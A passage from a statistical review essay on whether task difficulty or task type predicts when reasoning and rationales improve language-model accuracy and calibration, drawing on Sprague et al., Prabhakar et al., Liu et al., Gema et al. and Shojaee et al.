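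They also prove that a line fitted to the change and a line fitted to the final score miss each data point by the same amount. Label-only accuracy ($A$) accounts for 86% of the variance in the gain but only 28% of the variance in accuracy with rationales, even though the prediction errors are the same in both cases. The first percentage is higher because the gain varies more, and much of that extra variation comes from $A$ itself.

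### The other proxies share the baseline indirectly

The length of LLaMA-2's rationales is measured separately from label-only accuracy, but its correlation of 0.71 with the accuracy gain could still come from how the gain is calculated, because the gain contains $A$. If tasks with long rationales also tend to have low label-only accuracy, length will correlate with the gain for that reason alone. If length had no relation to accuracy with rationales, a correlation of −0.61 between length and label-only accuracy would be enough to produce the reported 0.71. Such a correlation is plausible, since arithmetic takes space to write out and is hard to do in a single step, but Zhu and colleagues do not report it.

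Tennant and colleagues warn about this kind of analysis. When the supposed cause is related to the starting value, its correlation with the change mixes its relationship with the starting value and its relationship with the outcome. That correlation can even have the opposite sign from the true effect.

The prompting experiment, which compares GPT-3.5's gain with LLaMA-2's label-only accuracy, has a milder version of the same weakness. GPT-3.5's gain is its accuracy with rationales minus its accuracy without them, and the latter probably resembles LLaMA-2's. A correlation of 0.64 between the two models' accuracies without rationales would account for the 0.60 that the study found, if GPT-3.5's accuracy with rationales were unrelated to either of those accuracies and its spread shrank as much as LLaMA-2's did.

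### Why the pattern is still real

Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) replied to the critique of stroke research in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*. They accept the formula but argue that a change in spread is itself a finding. Their argument goes back to Oldham, who wrote that the spread of a measurement should stay the same between two occasions unless something has changed it. Drawing numbers from two identical hats gives a correlation of −0.71, but it doesn't make the second set vary less than the first. The spread in the rationale study fell by almost two thirds, which needs an explanation.

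Chance error in the accuracies is unlikely to provide one. Each accuracy is an average over many test questions, and with 1,000 questions its standard error is at most 1.6 points. Chiolero and colleagues describe a correction, devised by the statistician Blomqvist, for the effect of such noise on the slope. If a share $\lambda$ of the variance in $A$ is noise, the corrected slope is:

$$\frac{\text{slope}+\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

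Even if noise made up 5% of the variance, the slope would only move from −0.80 to −0.79.

To avoid the shared-term problem, Oldham also proposed correlating the gain with the average of $A$ and $B$ instead of with $A$ alone. This correlation is zero whenever $A$ and $B$ have equal spreads, however closely they are related. For the 18 tasks it is about −0.80, which would be very unlikely by chance if the tasks were independent (p < 0.001). They are not fully independent, since four are arithmetic sets.

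Chiolero and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the test. It relates the change to the midpoint, although the question is about the starting value. It can also mislead if tasks differ widely in how much they change for reasons unrelated to where they started. But such differences make final accuracies more spread out than starting ones, and here the final accuracies were less spread out, so low-scoring tasks really did gain more from rationales.

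This still doesn't show that difficulty is the reason. Suppose that on every one of the tasks, easy or hard, rationales corrected 67% of the label-only model's wrong answers and spoiled 13% of its right ones. Accuracy with rationales would then be:

$$B=0.67\,(1-A)+0.87\,A=0.67+0.20\,A$$

That is the published line, including the break-even point near 84%. In this imaginary case, reasoning works equally well on all the tasks. The high-scoring ones lose accuracy only because they have few wrong answers to correct and many right answers to spoil. The practical advice would still be to use rationales where label-only training does badly, but it would be wrong to infer that reasoning is more effective on harder problems.

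Only question-by-question results can distinguish these possibilities. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports them for a method of giving hints to models that take images. Accuracy rose by an average of 6.17 points in the 13 combinations of model and benchmark with a starting accuracy below 85%, but by 0.98 points in the four combinations above that. The share of errors that the hints corrected did not fall as starting accuracy rose (r = +0.41, p = 0.10), and the share of right answers that they spoiled did not grow (r = −0.42, p = 0.09), so the gains were smaller because there were fewer errors to fix.

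Zhu and colleagues must have had similar data to find their 100 cases of harm, but they do not report how often rationales changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, on each task.

Answer format could also explain some of the narrowing. A model that guesses will score about 50% on questions with two options and close to zero on open-ended sums. Label-only accuracies therefore differ between the tasks even if the model has learned nothing about either. Once rationales enable the model to do the sums, most of that difference disappears.

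### The same accuracy inside the calibration gain

The correlation of 0.97 between the gains in accuracy and in calibration has the same weakness, because label-only accuracy is in both quantities.

If a label-only model gives the same answer in all ten samples for every question, its confidence is always 1, all its answers fall into the top bin, and its ECE is exactly $1-A$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* to show that two models with identical confidence can have different ECEs just because one is right more often. Across pairs of current models on several benchmarks, they found that larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in ECE (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons). Switching to the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), does not remove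 the problem, because for a fixed confidence above 0.5 it also improves as accuracy rises.

LLaMA-2's reported ECE values do not quite fit this extreme case. On MultiArith, the label-only ECE of 0.612 would imply an accuracy of 39%, which is possible. On GSM8K, an ECE of 0.581 would imply 42%, and the gain of 50.9 points would take the model to 93%, which is implausibly high for such a small, old model. The published line also predicts a gain of only 34 points from 42%. The ten answers must therefore have disagreed on some of the GSM8K questions. If GSM8K lies on the line, its label-only accuracy was about 20% and its mean confidence was at most 0.79.

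But the link doesn't require a confidence of 1. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. When this holds with and without rationales, and $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the mean confidences that go with accuracies $A$ and $B$, the fall in ECE is:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE}=(C_A-A)-(C_B-B)=\Delta\mathrm{Acc}+(C_A-C_B)$$

The gain in accuracy is thus one of the two parts of the gain in calibration. On GSM8K, the rise in accuracy accounts for 0.509 of the 0.544 fall in ECE. The correlation of 0.97 between label-only accuracy and the ECE gain arises in a similar way. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, training on rationales left an ECE of less than 0.1, so the gain was within 0.1 of the label-only ECE, whose formula already includes $A$.

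The arithmetic of the measures doesn't determine how confident a model will be. Label-only fine-tuning could have produced a model with low confidence on tasks where its accuracy was low, which would have left little ECE to remove. Instead, its confidence stayed far above its accuracy on arithmetic tasks, as expected from the hard-easy effect. The lower ECE after training on rationales also benefits anyone who relies on the model's confidence, but it isn't a second, independent piece of evidence that difficulty drives the effect.

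The fitted line between the two gains suggests how rationales affected confidence. Its slope would be 1 if changes in confidence were unrelated to changes in accuracy, but it is 0.75, so confidence fell less, or rose, on the tasks where accuracy improved most. (In the prompting experiment, the slope is 0.41.) The intercept is more informative. It predicts that ECE would fall by 0.046 on a task where accuracy did not change, which is only about a twelfth of the fall on GSM8K. By this estimate, rationales improve calibration even on a task that loses up to 6 points of accuracy, which helps to explain how ECE improved on 12 tasks when accuracy fell on 11.

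Training settings also affected confidence. In the search for better settings, the ECE gain on GSM8K dropped from 0.544 to 0.394, while the accuracy gain did not change. The questions were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The easiest step would be to publish accuracy and mean confidence for each task, with and without rationales. Anyone could then test whether a difficulty proxy predicts $B$, and calculate how much of the ECE gain comes from accuracy and how much from confidence.

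Measuring the starting value twice, a common remedy for shared error, would change little here. There is not much noise to remove, and if, for instance, half of the test questions were used for the difficulty proxy and the other half for the gain, a task with low label-only accuracy in one half would also have low accuracy in the other. A difficulty score from other models would be more independent but would probably still correlate with $A$. The outcome to predict should therefore be accuracy with rationales, with an adjustment for $A$ if necessary.

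Judging predictions by their error in percentage points would also help. Since $A$ is known, a prediction of the gain is wrong by the same amount as the matching prediction of $B$, and the shared term can't make it look better. Goldsmith and colleagues compare rival accounts of stroke recovery in this way, fitting each to part of the data and measuring its typical error on the rest. For the rationale study, one account could predict the gain using difficulty and another using only the kind of task. The test should hold out a whole category at a time, or the accounts will predict each arithmetic set from the other three.

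For example, Zhang (2026) argues in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* that reasoning helps with questions about the positions of objects in images when the spatial relation a model writes down is more accurate than its direct answer. Direct accuracy is used to calculate both the effect of reasoning and its predictor, which would inflate a correlation between them. But Zhang also predicted the effect for photographs outside the original data, with an average error of 1.3 points.

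To compare two models' calibration, Yang and colleagues propose reweighting the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other 40%, each right answer from the first gets a weight of 0.44 and each wrong one a weight of 6. This removes the difference in accuracy, but it can penalize justified confidence. A model that always reports 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but in this example reweighting would raise it to 0.5. Mean confidence, reported separately for right and wrong answers, would be easier to interpret.

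An even better experiment would make problems harder while keeping the subject, wording and answer format the same, for instance by adding digits to the numbers in a sum. The researchers would fine-tune a model with and without rationales at each level of difficulty, then count how many wrong answers the rationales corrected and how many right answers they made wrong. If difficulty itself makes reasoning more useful, the share of wrong answers corrected should rise with each level, or the share of right answers made wrong should fall.

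## Whether the kind of task explains more than difficulty

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the four arithmetic sets gained far more from rationales than any other task, so the kind of task alone could explain much of the pattern. Separating its effect from that of difficulty requires comparing tasks of the same kind that differ in difficulty, or equally hard tasks of different kinds. Several studies allow such comparisons, although most used models from 2023 and 2024.

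### Gains by category

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT*, surveyed published results and ran their own experiment. For the survey, they searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct answers on the same model and dataset. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without using the scores. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking coin flips or sorting words), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across the other categories, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

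However, the three categories with large gains were also the hardest to answer directly. Their average rose from 45.5 without reasoning to 56.9 with it, almost exactly the average for the other categories. Difficulty could therefore still explain why reasoning helped with mathematics and logic.

The experiment has the same ambiguity. The researchers tested 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets, once asking for an immediate answer and once asking the model to reason first. They use "soft reasoning" to describe tasks such as reading comprehension and murder mysteries, which go beyond simple inference but have no agreed formal method.

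| Category | Direct accuracy (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Except for soft reasoning, the gains shrink steadily as direct accuracy rises. Five averages can't show whether the subject or the difficulty causes this.

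### Difficulty within a category

Sprague and colleagues did not examine whether harder questions gain more within a category. But they published the score of every model on every dataset, and four pairs of datasets cover one kind of question at two levels of difficulty. GSM8K-Hard consists of the GSM8K word problems with larger numbers. ContextHub has logic puzzles at two levels, some that ask for a conclusion (deduction) and some that ask for an explanation (abduction). The fourth pair is the two ARC sets of science questions. These are the averages over the 14 models:

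| Dataset | Direct accuracy (%) | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32 | 52.2 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 13 | 30.6 |
| ContextHub deduction, level 1 | 41 | 11.8 |
| ContextHub deduction, level 2 | 40 | 9.3 |
| ContextHub abduction, level 1 | 44 | 12.4 |
| ContextHub abduction, level 2 | 37 | 9.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 93 | 0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85 | 2.5 |

In three of the four pairs, reasoning raised accuracy less on the harder set. All 14 models gained less on GSM8K-Hard than on GSM8K, even though their low direct accuracy on GSM8K-Hard left more room for improvement. Reasoning eliminated a net 77% of direct-answer errors on GSM8K but only 35% on GSM8K-Hard. Accuracy on MATH, which contains competition problems, rose 27.6 points, about half the gain on GSM8K's grade-school problems.

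GSM8K-Hard is an imperfect test because more than the arithmetic changed. Sprague and colleagues had some models write a Python program for each problem, then ran it to get the answer. Python handles large numbers as accurately as small ones, yet GPT-4o Mini's score with this method fell from 90.5% on GSM8K to 70.4% on GSM8K-Hard. When the model did the arithmetic itself, step by step, its score fell from 94.2% to 52.2%, so nearly half of that drop may have nothing to do with calculation. The models may have seen the original problems in training, the large numbers may make the stories implausible, or some of the reference answers may be wrong.

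ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are the only pair that favours the difficulty explanation, as they did in the fine-tuning study by Zhu and colleagues. The difference between them is small, and part of it comes from the answer format. On ARC-Challenge, the researchers' software could not find an answer in about 10% of the direct responses from Qwen 2 7B and GPT-4o Mini, the two models with the largest gains. Without these two models, the average gains are 1.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.4 on ARC-Easy.

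A weaker version of the difficulty explanation could still be true, in which reasoning helps most at medium difficulty and less on questions that are too hard even with reasoning. That would fit the mathematics results. But it differs from the claim that harder tasks gain more, and it needs a definition of "medium" that doesn't depend on where the gains are largest.

### The equals sign

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, provides a finer test. Sprague and colleagues found that the best predictor of which questions benefit from reasoning was an equals sign in the question or in the model's response. They attribute 95% of Llama 3.1 70B's gain on MMLU to questions with an equals sign, but that is one of the most favourable cases. The share was 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B. On average, these questions made up a tenth of the total and accounted for 57% of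 the gain.

The researchers also ran the analysis on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Dividing each group's contribution to the total gain by its share of the questions gives the gain within the group:

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Direct accuracy | 72% | 43% |
| Share of questions with an equals sign | 10% | 42% |
| Gain on questions with an equals sign | 21 points | 25 points |
| Gain on all other questions | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
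| Overall gain | 3.6 points | 11.7 points |

MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU and gains three times as much from reasoning overall, but nearly all of the extra gain comes from its larger share of mathematics. Within each group of questions, the gains are almost the same on both benchmarks. If only 10% of the MMLU-Pro questions had involved an equals sign, its overall gain would have been about 4.5 points.

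One weakness of this analysis is that the equals sign can come from the model's own reasoning. Whether a question counts as mathematical therefore depends partly on how the model approached it, and someone deciding whether to use reasoning doesn't have the response yet. The questions with equals signs may also be harder to answer directly than the others, but the published figures don't show whether they are.

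### A test on newer models

These results are now dated, because a prompt no longer determines whether a model reasons. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models with a reasoning mode to think step by step improved their accuracy little or not at all. Many recent models without such a mode also reasoned without being asked. A current test therefore has to switch thinking off or use a different model as the baseline.

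Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, did this with 27 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.5, on seven benchmarks. The researchers work at Lenovo, which sells servers, and they wanted to know when reasoning is worth its cost. They divided the gain in accuracy by the increase in the amount of text:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{reasoning}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{baseline}}}{\mathrm{Tokens}_{\text{reasoning}}/\mathrm{Tokens}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

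Wani and colleagues conclude that the structure of a task predicts the benefit of reasoning better than its difficulty does. Their score compares the points gained with the increase in tokens, so a gain of five points for five times as many tokens gives a score of 1. AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) had the highest average. LiveCodeBench (programming) and IFBench (following precise instructions) also averaged above 1, while MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) scored low.

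The best evidence that the kind of task explains more than difficulty comes from benchmarks with the same difficulty label. The paper labels both AIME and GPQA Diamond "hard", and both LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro "medium-hard", but only one benchmark in each pair had a high score. However, the researchers chose these labels themselves, one for each benchmark, and the labels may not match what the models find hard. The paper attributes some of the low scores to baseline models that already did well without reasoning. Those benchmarks were easy for those models, whatever their labels, so the result does not rule out difficulty as the explanation.

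The score also combines accuracy with token use. A computer program takes many tokens to write even without reasoning, whereas a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. The same amount of reasoning can therefore multiply the token count far more on a multiple-choice benchmark, and that increase alone can lower the benchmark's score.

The task categories need as much scrutiny as the difficulty labels. Wani and colleagues list IFBench under instruction following, but group it with multi-step tasks when explaining its high score. They treat GPQA as a test of knowledge, whereas Sprague and colleagues counted it as mathematical. In the older study, reasoning didn't improve GPQA scores, but every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so either the questions were too hard for those models or something was wrong with the scoring. If researchers can choose a category after seeing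 the results, the kind of task will always seem to explain them.

### Ciphers that separate steps from familiarity

A single task with adjustable parts avoids the problem of categories. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. The researchers could vary three things separately:

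- **Number of steps.** To decode a letter, one counts back through the alphabet, or forward if that is shorter. A shift of 4 takes 4 steps, a shift of 13 takes 13, and a shift of 25 takes only 1.
- **Familiarity.** A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is by far the most common in text from the web, because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.
- **Probability of the answer.** Some of the coded strings stood for ordinary words such as "mariner", and others for nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

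GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly, and averaged 32% when it decoded one letter per line. The accuracies for 100 strings of each type show how the three factors combine:

| Shift | Steps per letter | Accuracy on likely words | Accuracy on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (common) | 13 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 (rarer) | 4 | 53% | 8% |

GPT-4 did better with the familiar shift of 13 than with the shift of 4, on both words and nonsense, although the shift of 4 would be much easier if only the number of steps mattered. The probability of the answer made an even bigger difference than the choice of shift.

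The number of steps still affected the accuracy of the written reasoning. On likely words, GPT-4 got all the letters right in its written steps for 26 of the 100 strings at a shift of 4, but for only 16 at a shift of 13. Its final answers were still more accurate at a shift of 13, because it more often gave the right word after writing down wrong letters (55 times, compared with 34 at a shift of 4). Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had partly memorized rot-13 and could bypass its faulty steps.

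A statistical analysis of all 25 shifts found separate effects of steps, familiarity and answer probability. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps grew, except for the spike at 13. The study is therefore consistent with the difficulty explanation, but it identifies familiarity and answer probability as confounders. On ordinary benchmarks, hard questions may also be less familiar and have less predictable answers, in which case a correlation with difficulty will reflect all three factors.

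In one variation of the experiment, the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy became nearly perfect, although the underlying task was the same. In another, they told the model to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, and its accuracy fell back to about the level of direct answers. So on this task, the benefit of reasoning depends on what the reasoning contains, which the filler test by Zhu and colleagues could not show.

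### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

If reasoning did harm only because a task was easy, the harm should disappear on tasks that models find hard. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six types of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and predicted that models might do worse too. The prediction held for three.

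In the artificial grammar task, a model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and decides whether a new string follows them too. Reasoning first lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4% and Claude 3 Opus's from 70.7% to 62.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy did not change significantly.

In the face recognition task, the model picks out a person it has just seen from five pictures of people who fit the same verbal description. All six models did worse with reasoning, although the drop was not significant for one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

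In a task that tests rules with exceptions, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated rounds, with feedback. One feature predicts the right group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle has a unique licence plate. GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 rounds to learn all the labels when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight right answers, as if it kept applying the rule and ignoring the exceptions.

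The study is best known for a 36.3-point drop in accuracy on the grammar task, from 94.0% for GPT-4o to 57.7% for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. This comparison used 440 of the 4,400 questions, and because it is between two different models, reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. But most of the drop also appears within one model. In another test on 440 questions, GPT-4o fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned step by step.

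The other three types of task did not follow the prediction:

- People become worse at spotting that two statements contradict each other after trying to explain how both could be true. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such statements from 53.2% to 93.9%, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%.
- People judge the angle at which water will spill from a tilted glass better by imagining the movement than by thinking in words. None of the five models changed significantly.
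- People choose worse apartments if they deliberate over a long list of features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10 to 14 points with reasoning, while Llama 3.1 70B got much worse because it often failed to give an answer.

Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to differences between people and models. A model has learned formal logic from its training text, has never handled a glass, and can look back at every feature of an apartment. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them.

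They tested whether their method finds harm more often than chance. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 results from the data of Sprague and colleagues, and none had as large an average drop as their 50 results. This somewhat overstates the certainty, because their 50 results come from only six types of task and are not independent. Counted by type of task, the method succeeded in three of six, which is a more modest record.

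Easiness is a poor explanation for the losses. Claude 3 Opus recognized only 44% of the faces without reasoning, so the task was not easy for it, yet its accuracy fell to 29.6% with reasoning. Liu and colleagues also simplified the grammars, which are diagrams that generate strings by following arrows between nodes. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 23 percentage points with six nodes, 12 with five and 17 with four. With three nodes, the model got everything right with or without reasoning. The losses neither rose nor fell steadily as the diagrams shrank, but a smaller diagram was not always easier for the model, since its accuracy without reasoning was slightly lower with four nodes than with five.

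The apartment task varied difficulty more directly, by changing how much the best apartment stood out from the next best. Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor GPT-4o gained most from reasoning on the hardest choices, where the top two apartments were closest. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning added 12 points on the closest choices, 10 on the middle group and 14 on the clearest. For GPT-4o, the changes were −2, −1 and +7.

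The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than the task's difficulty. In an easier version of the vehicle task, reasoning was no longer a disadvantage once the researchers told the model to match licence plates. The instruction made the task easier in one sense, but it did so by changing what the model reasoned about.

### Longer reasoning on questions with distractions

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning can lower accuracy in models with a built-in reasoning mode, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In the natural tests, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

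One task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. Up to five distractions, such as statements about probability, appear in between. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but about 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. In the natural tests with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, while o3's was more stable. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, o3 improved with more reasoning in the controlled tests, while Claude Opus 4 dropped to about 80%.

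In the same study, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on GSM8K, MultiArith and ASDiv, which are also easy for these models. So an easy question is not enough for reasoning to cause harm. The distractions matter, even though they leave the actual question unchanged.

In another version, the researchers worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes. For example, they described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there are. o3 did better when more distractions made the paradox harder to recognize. Familiarity also affected the result with rot-13, but here it lowered accuracy because the familiar solution was wrong.

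In a more realistic task, models predict a student's grade from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time has by far the strongest correlation with the real grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved. Most models no longer got worse when they had 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades.

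Reasoning also hurt accuracy on hard questions. These were 200 logic puzzles in which the solver fills a grid, from 5×5 to 8×8, using a list of clues. In the natural tests, longer answers were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1. Results were less consistent in the controlled tests, where DeepSeek R1 still got worse, but Claude Opus 4 improved, then declined and then recovered. o3 improved on the 8×8 grids, but these were also the only puzzles without distracting clues, so the improvement could be due to either the greater difficulty or the lack of distraction.

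The natural tests hold difficulty constant because they compare several answers to the same question. They don't show that the extra length caused the errors, since a model may also write more after its reasoning has gone wrong. The controlled tests avoid most of this problem, and they also show losses on the counting task, at least for Claude Opus 4.

### Sequential steps as one meaning of difficulty

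The best argument for difficulty as the explanation is that mathematical and symbolic tasks may benefit from reasoning because they need more sequential steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers at once, it must fit all the steps into that computation, but if it reasons in writing, it can store one result and build on it. On this view, the kind of task matters only because it determines the number of steps.

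Sprague and colleagues provide good evidence for this mechanism. They separated planning a solution from carrying it out by first asking models to express each problem as a Python program. On GSM8K, having the program helped GPT-4o Mini very little until it could also write down intermediate results. It scored 33% when it answered directly, 39% when it had the program but couldn't work through the steps, and 92% when it could.

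But the number of sequential steps a question takes is different from its difficulty. The date of an obscure treaty is hard to recall but takes almost no steps, while adding up thirty small numbers takes many easy steps. Direct accuracy would be low on both, and a human might call the treaty question harder, but only the sum should benefit much from reasoning. The near-zero correlation that Kordi and colleagues found between reasoning steps and IRT difficulty on MATH fits this distinction.

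The number of steps in a task doesn't fully explain when reasoning helps either. MuSiQue questions combine several facts in an explicit sequence of steps, such as identifying a person and then finding that person's birthplace. Yet the 14 models tested by Sprague and colleagues scored about one point lower on average with reasoning. The researchers attribute their result on a similar dataset to the individual steps being too simple to need much working out. The logic games from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam, require long chains of deductions, but reasoning raised average accuracy on them only from 26% to 28%, probably because the models made too many mistakes along the way. Guessing would give 20%.

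The comparison of GSM8K with GSM8K-Hard supports the same conclusion. GSM8K-Hard uses larger numbers, which add hidden steps to each calculation. The models' reasoning was about 30% longer on it, but the gain from reasoning was smaller. Reasoning seems to help most when a task needs more steps than a model can do at once and the model can carry out each step reliably. Harder tasks are more likely to meet the first condition but less likely to meet the second, so a single scale of difficulty cannot represent both.

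## Puzzles whose size can be set

Adding disks to a Tower of Hanoi makes the puzzle longer without changing its rules, so such puzzles allow a direct test of difficulty within one kind of task. The best-known test of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple. They turned to puzzles because their results on competition mathematics were ambiguous. Thinking gave models a larger advantage on the AIME 2025 problems than on those from 2024, which could mean either that the newer problems were harder or that the models had seen more of the older ones in training. Human contestants had done better on the newer problems, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

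### Four puzzles and three regimes

The puzzles have short rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker jumping: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones across a single gap. Checkers only move forward, by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
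- River crossing: take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- Blocks world: rearrange two stacks of blocks into one stack in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that shares its base. Only the Claude comparison keeps the weights the same. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A program checked the list of moves, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

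The results fell into three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, models did as well without thinking as with it, or better. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking gave a clear advantage. On the largest, accuracy was zero either way, although the thinking models held out for longer. Claude with thinking was nearly always right with five disks, which take 31 moves. DeepSeek-R1 was right 18.2% of the time with eight disks and failed completely with nine. The point of failure varied a lot between puzzles:

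| Puzzle | Fewest moves needed | Where thinking models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks | $2^n-1$ | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker jumping, $n$ of each colour | $(n+1)^2-1$ | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River crossing, $n$ pairs | grows roughly in line with $n$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks world, $n$ blocks | grows roughly in line with $n$ | about 30 blocks |

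The difficulty explanation depends most on the first regime, where the evidence is weakest. With 25 attempts, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 6 points, so small gaps between models could be due to chance. One of the two comparisons also gave each model the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. A model that answers briefly gets more attempts under this rule, so it can score higher without being more accurate on each attempt. The answer to these puzzles is also a list of steps, so a model with thinking switched off still writes down each move before the next, unlike a model that has to give the result of a long sum at once.

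The researchers also examined Claude's reasoning. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to four disks, it often found a correct solution early and then considered wrong ones. In one example with two disks, Claude wrote down the right three moves and then went over them six more times, partly because the goal description seemed to contain a typo. The extra reasoning used more tokens, but the final answer was still correct.

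As the puzzles got larger, the models' reasoning grew longer up to a point and then shortened as accuracy approached zero, even though most attempts were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a basic limit on how reasoning scales, but the drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) had already reported such a drop in o3-mini on Tents, a logic puzzle played on a grid. The model's reasoning was longest at about 100 squares, but the other models in the study showed no such peak.

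Newer models don't write less on the hardest puzzles either, at least over the range tested. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest level to 5.7% at the highest, while its average output rose from about 4,150 tokens to 19,900. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, two Chinese open models, also wrote the most at the highest level, where they solved at most 1% of the puzzles.

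### Moves, search and familiarity

Puzzle size meets two of the requirements for a good difficulty proxy because the researcher sets it before the model answers and can vary it within one kind of task. Within each of the four puzzles, accuracy fell as the number of moves rose.

The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty when comparing different puzzles. Claude could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing that takes 11. One reason may be that the Tower of Hanoi needs no search. A simple rule solves it: on every odd move, shift the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, and on every even move, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. River crossing has no such rule at this size. Some people have to cross back, and a legal crossing can lead to a dead end.

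But search doesn't fully explain the difference. Eight disks can be arranged in $3^8=6{,}561$ ways, whereas three pairs and a boat have at most $2^7=128$ arrangements, many of them illegal. A program that tried every arrangement would finish the river crossing first. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that the difference comes from familiarity, since large river-crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web. This explanation is less convincing for three pairs and a boat that holds two, which is the classic form of the puzzle.

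In its reasoning on an even smaller crossing puzzle, with two pairs, Claude misapplied the rule about who may be together, rejecting several legal crossings and then accepting an illegal one. This suggests that misreading a rule is another cause of failure, and neither the number of moves nor the amount of search measures how easy a rule is to misread.

Shojaee and colleagues accept that puzzle size is mainly useful for comparisons within one puzzle. "Medium complexity" therefore has no fixed meaning across puzzles, and the boundaries between the regimes have to be set using the same accuracies they are supposed to explain.

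### Objections and repeat experiments

The most serious error in the original study was including river-crossing puzzles that have no solution and counting them as failures. With a boat for three, the puzzle cannot be solved for six or more pairs. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases in a revised version, but argued that their conclusion still held because most models had already failed with three pairs.

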